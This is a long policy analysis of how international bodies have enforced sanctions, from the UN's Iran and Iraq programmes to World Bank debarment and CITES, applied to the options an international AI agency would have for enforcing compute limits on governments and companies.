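After the vote, Locetta said that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Another American ambassador had earlier accused Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by repeatedly buying Iranian ballistic missiles and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports these accusations without supporting evidence. If they are true, a panel would soon have been investigating a permanent member again.

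Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, said that the resolution had no legal basis and that Washington had chosen confrontation by insisting on a vote. This is more believable than his explanation for the North Korea veto, because Russia had rejected the Iran snapback from the start but had voted to renew the North Korea panel a year before its veto ended that panel. A government that believes the sanctions no longer exist would naturally refuse to appoint people to monitor them. Russia may also be glad to avoid the scrutiny, and the votes do not show which reason mattered more.

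Russia and China do not oppose every panel. On 30 November 2026 the Council unanimously extended the panel on Al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, until the end of 2027 (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee*, 2026). Locetta, however, saw the Iran veto as part of a wider effort, and mentioned delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic.

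After the veto, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and would concentrate on getting the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list, Anadolu Agency reported. Both still require Russian and Chinese consent. By 1 October the United States was also pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). One possible model was the North Korea team, the MSMT. Washington also continued to use its own sanctions. On the day of the veto, it sanctioned two companies and three people it accused of helping Iran move money through digital currencies.

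### What snapback left unprotected

Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions, the decision a veto most obviously threatened, but not the smaller decisions that monitoring depends on. A panel needs experts, a chair for the committee it works under, a mandate renewed every year and money from the UN budget, which the General Assembly approves separately. A government that cannot stop the sanctions from returning can still block one of these.

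A stronger design would have settled these matters in 2015, while the permanent members still agreed. The resolution could have let the Secretary-General appoint the experts without the committee's approval, and given them a mandate for as long as the sanctions lasted. It could also have let them publish their reports directly and guaranteed their budget. Russia and China might have refused, since these terms would have created an investigation they could not stop. But they did accept snapback, and appointments probably looked like a minor detail when everyone hoped the experts would never be needed.

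The IAEA already has some of this protection. Its inspectors are permanent staff who do not need a new mandate from the Security Council each year, and no state has a veto on its board. This let the IAEA keep reporting on Iran throughout 2026 and refer Iran to the Council despite Russian and Chinese opposition. The inspectors did not get into the bombed sites, because they still needed Iran's permission.

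## International bodies that have had financial leverage of their own

The IAEA could report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but the IAEA itself had little money or trade to withhold from Iran. Some other international bodies have had more. For almost seven years the UN collected the payments for nearly all of Iraq's legal oil exports, and the World Bank can bar a builder from every project it finances without asking any government to pass a law.

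### How the UN came to hold Iraq's oil money

The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the army out in early 1991, but the Council kept the embargo, and ordinary Iraqis ran short of food and medicine. The Council offered that year to let Iraq sell some oil under UN control. Iraq refused until 1996, when it accepted the terms of resolution 986 (1995).

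Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN kept Iraq's oil earnings in an escrow account and could release the money only for agreed purposes.

1. Iraq chose a buyer for its oil, and the UN checked that the price was fair.
2. The buyer's bank issued a letter of credit, a promise to pay once it had the right documents. The promise was to the UN's account and not to Iraq.
3. Inspectors from a Dutch company, Saybolt, checked the oil going onto the tanker.
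4. The buyer's payment went into the escrow account, at the New York branch of the French bank BNP (later BNP Paribas).
5. Iraq ordered food, medicine and other goods from suppliers it chose, and the UN reviewed the contracts. When inspectors had confirmed that the goods were in Iraq, BNP paid the supplier from the account.

Iraq's many creditors could not seize the money in the account, which had the UN's legal immunity, or the oil, which resolution 986 protected for as long as Iraq owned it.

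The resolution at first allowed sales of $1 billion every 90 days, but the Council later raised the limit and then removed it. The United Nations' *Office of the Iraq Programme* puts total exports at 3.4 billion barrels, worth about $65 billion. From December 2000, 72% of the money went to humanitarian needs and 25% to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The UN kept 2.2% for its costs and spent the remaining 0.8% on weapons inspections in Iraq.

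That 0.8% would come to about $520 million if it applied to all $65 billion. The weapons inspectors therefore had far more money than a panel of experts, and it came from Iraq itself. Even so, Iraq kept them out from December 1998 to November 2002.

### What the Volcker inquiry found

The Oil-for-Food Programme ended in November 2003, after the American-led invasion. Amid reports of bribery, the UN set up an inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank. The inquiry's summary in ReliefWeb's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* credits the programme with reversing a worsening food crisis and undoubtedly saving many lives. The inquiry also found that Iraq had illegally made a lot of money from the programme.

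Iraq did this mainly by exploiting its right to choose its trading partners. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), Iraq favoured companies from countries it considered friendly, especially permanent members of the Council that might ease the sanctions. Russian companies got almost a third of the oil. From late 2000 Iraq also made buyers pay a secret surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel, into accounts it controlled in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at its embassies. The surcharge brought in $229 million.

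Kickbacks from suppliers brought in much more, about $1.55 billion. In one case, the French branch of Siemens was selling turbine parts to Iraq's electricity ministry. Ministry records show a price of €489,250, to which the ministry added 10% for "services". Siemens then submitted a contract for €538,175 to the UN. The inquiry found a receipt for €43,925, most of the extra 10%, at a bank in Jordan. If the records are right, the UN was funding the kickback from its own account. Siemens told the inquiry that it could not confirm the allegations.

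Contracts with 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers involved kickbacks, although the inquiry cautioned that a company might not have known what its agent was doing.

By the inquiry's count, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the programme and bought $34.5 billion of goods. Its illegal income from these deals was $1.8 billion, less than 3% of the oil money. It earned about six times as much, $10.99 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme, much of it to Jordan, Turkey and Syria. The UN's inspectors had no mandate to stop the smuggling. The escrow account depended on other governments to block all other oil sales, and some of Iraq's neighbours did not.

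The UN also had to rely on a commercial bank, BNP, that served oil buyers as well. BNP held the escrow account, and its offices issued about 72% of the letters of credit for oil purchases. Many buyers were little-known companies fronting for large oil traders, some of which asked BNP's Geneva office to keep their names out of the documents. The Geneva office agreed and did not tell the UN or BNP's New York branch. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no evidence that BNP knew its accounts were being used for surcharges, but concluded that the bank was better placed than anyone to ask and had not done so. BNP replied that it had met its obligations and that the UN had already approved the buyers.

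Nobody at the UN was clearly in charge either. The 661 Committee, the sanctions committee for Iraq, kept control of many decisions while the Secretariat ran the programme day to day. The inquiry also found that Benon Sevan, who headed the programme, had corruptly received oil allocations, which he denied.

Committee members stopped the surcharges by delaying approval of the oil price until after a tanker had loaded, so a buyer could no longer count on a profit large enough to cover the surcharge. Demand fell, and Iraq gave up the surcharges in autumn 2002. But members also used their power over contracts to hold up goods for Iraq. By mid-2002 these holds, most of them placed by the United States, covered more than $5 billion of goods that might have had military uses, including equipment for water and power plants.

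### Compensation for the invasion of Kuwait

The Council created the United Nations Compensation Commission in 1991 to pay people, companies and governments that had suffered losses because of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The commission could decide what Iraq owed, but it had very little to pay out until Iraqi oil sales resumed. After that, 30% of the proceeds went directly from the escrow account to the commission's fund.

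The Commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion. It accepted 1.5 million and awarded $52.4 billion, around 15% of what claimants had asked for, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022). Iraq made the last payment on 13 January 2022. It had kept paying after Saddam Hussein fell, although the Council cut the share of oil revenue it owed to 5% in 2003 and the Commission later lowered it to 3%. Payments stopped from October 2014 to April 2018 while Iraq was fighting the Islamic State, according to India Today's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*.

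Few international bodies have collected so much from a state that broke the law. The Commission took its share of Iraq's oil revenue before Iraq received the rest, so it did not have to persuade Iraq to pay. After 2003 the revenue went into an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so the United States was again holding it. Later Iraqi governments had their own reason to keep paying, because they wanted the Council to lift the obligations left over from the war.

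### How development banks exclude contractors

The World Bank lends governments tens of billions of dollars a year for roads, power lines, hospitals and other projects. The borrowing government hires the contractors, but its loan agreement requires it to follow the Bank's rules. Those rules exclude companies the Bank has debarred for fraud or corruption, so a debarment takes effect without any new law.

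The Bank's investigators bring a case to its chief suspension and debarment officer, who can recommend a sanction. The sanction takes effect unless the company contests it, in which case the case goes to a separate Sanctions Board. The Board uses much the same standard of proof as panels of experts, but the company can see the evidence and answer it before the final decision, which Yassin Kadi could not do before the UN listed him. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), about a fifth of cases went to the Board between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, and the Board often shortened the penalty.

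By mid-2025 the World Bank had sanctioned 850 companies and people under this system, which began in the 2007 financial year. The Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion Fiscal Year 2025* shows that half did not contest the decision and nearly a third settled. Of the 850, 87 were from China, more than from any other country.

The World Bank can debar even a state-owned company from a powerful country. In May 2026 it debarred China National Technical Import and Export Corporation for 18 months because the company had failed to disclose existing contracts and lawsuits when it bid for electricity projects in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Maldives (World Bank, 2026). The company accepted responsibility in a settlement and promised to set up a compliance programme. China is one of the Bank's largest shareholders, but it has no veto over such cases.

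Since 2010 the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks have also enforced each other's debarments. Robert Zoellick, then the World Bank's president, summed up the message as "steal and cheat from one, get punished by all" (FCPA Professor, 2010). The agreement, published by the World Bank, covers only public decisions that exclude someone for more than a year and come within ten years of the misconduct. The bank must also have reached the decision through its own process, rather than adopting one from a national court or another international body. Any of the five can decline to enforce a debarment that conflicts with its own legal or institutional rules. In the 2025 financial year the World Bank enforced 20 debarments by the other banks, 16 of them from the Inter-American bank.

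Debarment only excludes a company from contracts that these banks finance. The company can still work for private clients and for governments that borrow elsewhere, and it keeps its bank accounts. Debarment therefore has no effect on a company that does no development work.

The Bank's influence over governments also shrinks as they stop borrowing. Its lending to China fell from $2.42 billion in 2017 to $750 million in 2025 and will end by 2031 (Hashim, 2026, *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031*). The Bank will still have leverage over Chinese contractors, which will need its approval to work on projects it funds in other countries.

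### Trade as a penalty and a reason to join

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), in force since 1975, has a small core budget of around $6 million a year. Its leverage comes from permits. A country has to issue a permit to export a protected animal or plant, or a product made from one, such as crocodile leather, and other members should refuse shipments without a permit. If a country's laws or controls are too weak, the treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that all members stop trading with it in some or all protected species. Like FATF's lists, these recommendations are not binding, but most members follow them because their customs services already check the permits.

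The suspensions can work quickly. Members stopped the trade with Thailand in 1991, and within a year Thailand had passed a new wildlife law and got the suspension lifted. In March 2023 CITES recommended suspending the trade with Mexico for doing too little to protect the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in nets set illegally for another fish, the totoaba. Mexico submitted a better plan, and CITES withdrew the recommendation after 17 days.

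A new law or plan does not necessarily save any animals, though, and only about ten vaquitas were left. The penalty also fell on Mexico's legal exporters instead of the smugglers who sell totoaba bladders to China, because smugglers do not apply for permits.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to get countries to join. From 1990 members could not import the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries. A country outside the treaty could avoid the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Because the ban was part of the treaty, it applied to countries that stayed out without a separate vote on each one. The ban probably influenced the decision of South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, to join in 1992.

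China and India objected instead to paying for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of projects, and members agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Seven developing and seven developed countries run it. If they cannot agree, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so no single country has a veto. The fund pays for many projects in instalments and can reduce the next payment if a country exceeds its limits.

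By 2009 every UN member had joined the Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it first covered. The fund and the trade ban deserve only part of the credit, because few companies made CFCs and several of the largest had substitutes to sell. The treaty's bodies still depended on national police. In 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

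### What the IAEA and the OPCW can do to a violator

Proposals for an AI agency more often look to weapons inspectorates than to development banks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in its plan to limit the computing power available for training AI. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute and Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention set out what the two bodies can do when a state breaks the rules.

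| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the state to correct the violation | The board does this | The Executive Council does this |
| Withdraw benefits | The board can cut aid from the agency or its members and ask for nuclear material and equipment back | The conference of all members can restrict the state's rights under the treaty |
| Suspend membership rights | The General Conference can, by a two-thirds vote, for persistent violations | The same power as above, usually after the state has missed a deadline |
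| Organise economic pressure | No general power | The conference can recommend joint measures to members |
| Refer the case upward | The board must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | The conference refers especially serious cases to the same two UN bodies |

North Korea showed how little the IAEA's own penalties can matter. On 10 June 1994, after North Korea had obstructed inspections, the IAEA's board suspended all agency aid to the country except medical projects. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. It valued the aid far less than its nuclear programme, and by leaving it escaped any further penalty the agency could impose on a member.

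The OPCW's main case is Syria. In April 2021 its members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, after investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons. In November 2023 they also recommended that governments stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria. Neither decision added much to the American and European sanctions already in place. The Security Council could have ordered every country to act, but in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks.

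Like the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals, including some that ordinary industry uses, with these countries. This gives a country with a chemical industry a reason to join, but it does not help the OPCW punish a member that cheats.

### Where the leverage came from

In most of these cases, the body already controlled money or access that somebody wanted. The World Bank offers contracts, the Montreal Protocol's fund could pay for new factories, and CITES can interrupt a legal trade. The IAEA's aid gave it similar leverage, but this failed against North Korea because North Korea did not want the aid enough. Withholding money or access works best against violators who want to keep dealing with the body, and they may not be the most dangerous ones.

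Iraq is the exception, because the UN controlled money that Iraq had earned itself. Iraq's military defeat in early 1991, the usual explanation, is only partly the reason, since Iraq refused the UN's terms for more than five years afterwards. It accepted them because other governments' customs services and navies had kept most of its oil off the market. No other country since has faced both a military defeat and an embargo that nearly every government, including all five permanent members, had agreed to enforce.

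Even then, the UN's authority over banks was narrow. BNP had to follow the programme's rules because it had signed a contract with the UN. When the inquiry later asked the bank's Geneva staff about particular customers, BNP refused to let them answer, citing Swiss bank secrecy. None of the bodies described here could order a private bank to block somebody else's payment. Iraq's ministries collected kickbacks through accounts held in other people's names in Amman, and only the Jordanian authorities could have made the bank there freeze the accounts.

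## Could an international AI agency enforce financially without Washington?

An international AI agency would also have to ask national authorities to freeze any account. No such agency exists, and the governments that would have to create one disagree about whether they want it.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States opposes global regulation of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He opposed global regulation again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Between those dates, the heads of large American AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. Görgen objects in *The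 AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that the pledge provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reports that after they met again in November, Trump said they would work out joint safety measures. So far the two governments have announced talks and principles, but no inspections or penalties.

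China has also founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", none of which requires power over banks.

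In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can give orders. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped set them up, said the first chance to give them "more teeth" would come in 2027 or 2028 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*).

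Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only some large AI companies and their home governments can slow AI down. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) similarly describes a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI.

### What the draft treaties say about penalties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An Executive Council, initially only the United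 States and China, would run the treaty by consensus, and a technical body under it would coordinate the monitoring.

Under Article XI, a government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could require more monitoring, require the government to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues modelled these powers on the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to their notes, the Council could also take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, as the OPCW can.

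Article XI does not name anyone who would have to answer a call for sanctions. Article XII includes asset restrictions among the steps governments should normally try before Protective Actions, but it does not require anyone to impose them or specify whose assets they would cover. The draft would require every member to do other things, such as keep AI chips away from countries outside the treaty and set up a domestic agency to penalise researchers who do forbidden work.

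The draft is much more specific about Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member could take such action on credible evidence, and the Council would review it afterwards. The draft therefore offers very little between a non-binding call for sanctions and an attack on a data centre. An asset freeze with a clear enforcer would fill part of that gap, and would be much less likely than an attack to start a war.

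The consensus rule creates another difficulty, because China and the United States would each have to agree to any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to watch each other with their own intelligence services and to act alone if necessary. That is realistic, but it means the treaty's institutions would mostly enforce the rules against other countries.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, which would oversee audits of developers and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Several institutes already exist, which would save time. But they have no power over bank accounts, so if a developer ignored the order, its own government would have to act.

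Their review of other proposals also shows how much governments would have to agree on before anyone could be in breach. Proposed thresholds for regulating a model range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation. Chip licences and limits built into the hardware would prevent violations in advance, much as employers withhold tax before paying wages. If someone broke the rules anyway, "regulators" would seize illicit chips or fine data centres, the equivalent of collecting back taxes. The description of these penalties does not specify whether the regulators are national or international. This matters because a government can easily fine a private data centre on its own territory but is unlikely to fine one it runs itself.

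Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two kinds of enforcement in the existing literature. The first is the usual threat of sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The second is for governments to hold keys to each other's AI hardware, which they can stop by withholding the keys. Finke expects that without such keys, great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

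### Which tasks an agency could do itself

Financial enforcement involves several tasks, and a treaty could hand over some of them much more easily than others.

| Task | The agency's possible role | What it would need from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the money | Share | Bank, customs and company records |
| Naming violators | Own | A treaty that lets it decide |
| Binding banks | Request | National laws, ideally passed in advance |
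| Blocking payments | Request, except for money it holds | Banks and regulators that act on its findings |
| Punishing those who do not comply | Share | Fines and prosecutions; it could withhold its own benefits |
| Granting relief | Share | A promise to lift freezes when it withdraws a finding |

Finding the money would be hardest with small violators, because a large AI company's money is in well-known places. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of the Nvidia chips common in 2025 cost about $500,000 and could perform 10²² calculations in around a week. At that rate, those chips would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, but 160 of them, costing roughly $5 million, could do it in ten weeks. A payment of that size looks ordinary to a large bank, so an agency would probably have more success tracing the chips and then asking a government who had paid for them.

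The agency could name violators on its own if the treaty gave it that power, but it would have to defend its findings if challenged. A claim that a company exceeded a set number of calculations is fairly easy to test. Defending a claim that the company's model is too dangerous is much harder because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, the British government's AI institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

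Financial enforcement would also have to be quick. A hold in the 1267 Committee can delay a listing for nine months, whereas the fastest construction of a data centre for the most advanced AI took around four months, according to Finke.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues requires Protective Actions to end once its members certify that the violation has stopped, but Articles XI and XII have no such rule for sanctions. A government that gave up its chips could still have its money frozen, as North Korea did for months after Washington had agreed to return its funds. The agency could promise sanctions relief only if members had agreed in advance to lift their freezes when it withdrew a finding.

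### Sending the case to the Security Council

In the first of four possible designs, the agency would investigate and the Security Council would impose the sanctions. The best argument for this design is that every UN member would have to comply, including countries that had refused to join the AI treaty, and this duty would override their other treaty obligations. Governments and banks already have procedures for applying UN sanctions lists. The Council can also act quickly when its permanent members agree, as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test.

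But the two leading AI powers can each veto sanctions against themselves. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

The permanent members could agree in advance to a procedure like snapback, so that sanctions would start unless the Council voted to stop them. They would be giving up the power to veto sanctions before knowing who would need that protection. The Iran case shows that they could still block the appointments that monitoring depends on.

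### Freezes by treaty members

A treaty could avoid the Council. Its members would pass laws requiring their banks to freeze the assets of anyone the agency named, much as Canada's regulations already apply to new names on the UN's North Korea list. The freeze would start within hours of the agency publishing a finding, without another vote.

This is the strongest option for an agency that wants to be independent of Washington. If the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Japan and Singapore joined, its findings would bind banks in most of the big financial centres outside the United States and China. These countries hold a lot of foreign money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments, including the United States, froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of that money was in Europe, much of it at a single Belgian institution under European law.

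The freeze would depend on how well each member supervised its banks. Most countries do poorly in FATF's ratings on weapons-related sanctions, and an AI treaty would rely on the same regulators and compliance officers. The members would need something like FATF's peer evaluations to find out which of them were really applying the freeze.

Courts could also overturn the agency's freezes. Scher and colleagues expect much of the evidence of violations to come from national intelligence services, which dislike showing it to judges. After the Kadi cases, a European court would probably lift a freeze if nobody could support the agency's reasons with evidence. The treaty would therefore need an independent review panel that could see secret material, and some findings would have to wait until investigators had evidence they could disclose.

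Countries outside the treaty would have no duty to freeze a violator's assets. According to Chesterman, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that the seven G7 countries had joined all the most prominent international AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. If an AI treaty had a similar membership, a violator could keep its money in many countries outside it.

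### Money the agency already holds

Under a third design, the agency would collect money in advance and keep it if it found a violation. Each government could pay a deposit when it joined, and a company could post a bond before a large training run. The agency could also run a fund for safety research or shared computing and cut off members that broke the rules.

An AI agency with a deposit could act as directly as the UN did with Iraq's oil money, because no bank or foreign government would have to obey an order. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which holds deposits for central banks, could hold the money under its legal immunities. Dollars would still depend on accounts in New York, so the agency would do better to hold euros and Swiss francs.

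The treaty would also have to stop governments from withdrawing their deposits just before a finding. North Korea left the IAEA three days after losing its aid. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, and the agency could keep the deposit until the notice period ended and inspectors finished any open case.

The main difficulty is the size of the deposit. American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so a deposit of $10 billion would not deter a government that thought it was about to gain a decisive lead. A deposit big enough to deter the United States or China would be more than most other countries could pay. The treaty could set deposits in proportion to each country's computing power, but the countries with the most chips would then have the most reason to stay out.

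### American sanctions

The last design leaves punishment to the United States. The agency would publish its findings, and Washington would sanction the people and companies named in them. Most international banks would comply to protect their dollar business. The sanctions would work against money in countries that had never signed the treaty. The United States already has the lawyers, investigators and legal powers.

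Congress could make the arrangement more dependable. Its 2010 law on Iran tied American penalties for foreign banks to a UN list, and a similar law could use an AI agency's list. But such laws usually let the president grant exceptions, and a president who regards international oversight as a "globalist scheme" might grant many. The agency would also have no control over when the sanctions ended.

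The United States could even use its financial power against the agency. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, partly over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Some of the sanctioned officials had trouble using banks in Europe. Inspectors investigating an American AI company would have to consider whether the same could happen to them.

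### Chips as an alternative to money

AI development has a physical bottleneck that most sanctioned trade lacks. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies a machine essential for making them. A few governments could therefore deny a violator new chips without needing thousands of banks to cooperate. The draft treaty would also let members stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

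This leaves an agency dependent on Washington. The United States controls exports of Nvidia's designs and has also used its influence over TSMC and ASML. It was still changing its rules in November 2026, when new American curbs on AI chips were among the strains on relations with China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Denying a violator new chips also works slowly, because it can keep using the chips it has for several years, and China is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues suggest a faster method, letting the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if nobody could verify how they were being used. That would work better than freezing an account, but the technology is immature, and the United States and China would each have to give the other some control over its data centres.

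### Four invented violators

Suppose the treaty exists and the agency has solid evidence against each of four hypothetical violators. The first is a company in a small member state that secretly trains a banned model on chips it bought through a front company. The second is a middle power that never joined, sells oil and is friendly with Russia. The other two are China and the United States. Both are members, and each has allowed a banned project at home.

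| Invented violator | Security Council | Freeze by members | Deposit or benefits | American sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a small member state | Works unless a permanent member protects it | Works on money in member states | Its government loses money and has a reason to act | Work if Washington is interested |
| Middle power outside the treaty | Russia would probably veto | Reaches only what it keeps in member states | Nothing to withhold | Strong against large banks, if Washington is interested |
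| China | China would veto | Legal but very costly for members | Too small to deter it | Mostly limited to small banks and companies |
| United States | The United States would veto | Members would risk American retaliation | Too small to deter it | None |

The company is the easiest case, and the agency could deal with it without Washington. The company's bank is in a member state and would have to block the account under local law, even if it held dollars. The small state might have weak regulators, but its own deposit would give it a reason to send the police. American help would matter mainly if the company had moved its money to a country outside the treaty.

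The middle power would be harder to stop. Treaty members could freeze its foreign reserves in their own banks and stop buying its oil. They could stop a bank in a third country from handling the country's payments only by threatening that bank's access to euros or yen. That threat would have some force, but probably much less than a threat to cut off dollars. After 2018, European governments could not persuade their own large companies to stay in Iran against American wishes. Without the United States, the agency could make the project more expensive but would be unlikely to stop it. Washington might do better, or it might decide the country was too useful an ally to punish.

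None of the four designs would do much against China. Its veto protects it in the Council, and the United States has never cut off any of China's four largest banks. Treaty members could freeze Chinese assets, but they would risk their trade with the world's second-largest economy. They might accept that risk if they believed Chinese superintelligence was months away, but they would be very unlikely to do so over a disputed reading of electricity use at one data centre.

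The United States could protect itself in the same way and would also control the strongest financial weapon. But other governments have some power over American companies that want to sell to their citizens. Between 2017 and 2019, the European Commission fined Google about €8 billion in three competition cases, although a court later annulled the smallest fine. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wants every country to go further and exclude from its market any AI company that fails basic safety requirements. This could hurt a company that depends on foreign customers, but it would not stop a secret project funded by the Pentagon.

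An agency without Washington could therefore enforce its rules against companies in member states and put some pressure on middle powers. It could produce evidence against either of the two leading AI powers, but any serious punishment would have to come from the other power or from a large group of countries willing to accept heavy losses.

### Who monitors, and who could stop them

The agency's evidence would be useful even where its penalties failed, so how its monitoring staff is set up matters more than the size of any deposit. The UN's panels lost their mandates or never got started because governments had several opportunities to interfere. The draft treaty removes only some of those opportunities.

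| Choice | UN panel of experts | IAEA | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Usually a year | Permanent | No end date, with a review every three years |
| Appointment | Secretary-General, if no committee member objects | Board chooses the head, and all members approve | Executive Council chooses the head |
| Money | Mostly the UN budget | Contributions from all members | Contributions from Council members |
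| Main voting rule | Consensus in the committee, veto in the Council | Majority of the board | Consensus of the Council |
| Reports | To the committee, then normally public | To the board, which decides on release | All information to the United States and China |

A standing mandate would prevent a single vote from ending the inspections. But governments may be reluctant to create inspectors they can never get rid of, and a bad agency could survive for decades. Finke describes a related problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date. AI developers who expect an agreement to end can prepare to resume work, and governments can come under pressure as the renewal vote approaches. A reasonable compromise would be to review the agency regularly and let its staff continue working unless a large majority votes to close it. The draft treaty's review conferences are close to this, since failing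 to agree at one would not end the monitoring.

The draft is weaker on appointments. The Executive Council would choose the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. If China and the United States could not agree on a candidate, the post might stay empty, as the chairs of the UN's sanctions committees did in 2026. The treaty should name a deputy who takes over automatically, or let another body choose after a deadline. Members could still object to a candidate, but they should have to give reasons and should not be able to object indefinitely.

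The same applies to individual inspectors. The draft requires both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection to approve the team for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. This is meant to keep spies out, but a government with something to hide could reject one team after another. If both countries approved a large list of inspectors once a year, the agency could draw a team from it without asking again.

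Governments can also quietly stop an investigation by withholding money. Under the draft, only the Council's members pay, so at first the agency would depend on Washington and Beijing, and either could cripple it by not paying. Contributions from every member would spread the risk. A small fee on AI chips would be better still, because revenue would grow with the industry. A 0.1% fee would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of chips sold, far more than any UN panel has had. National customs or tax offices would have to collect the fee, so a hostile government could still withhold its own share, but not the shares collected by other countries.

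The draft's main weakness is its voting rule. Both Council members must agree to a challenge inspection, so either could block inspections of its own data centres. If the Council expanded, every new member would get the same power. The IAEA's board decides by majority, so China and Russia could not stop it from referring Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. An AI agency could start inspections and publish findings by majority vote, and set a higher threshold for freezes and the loss of deposits. The accused government would be able to reply but not vote.

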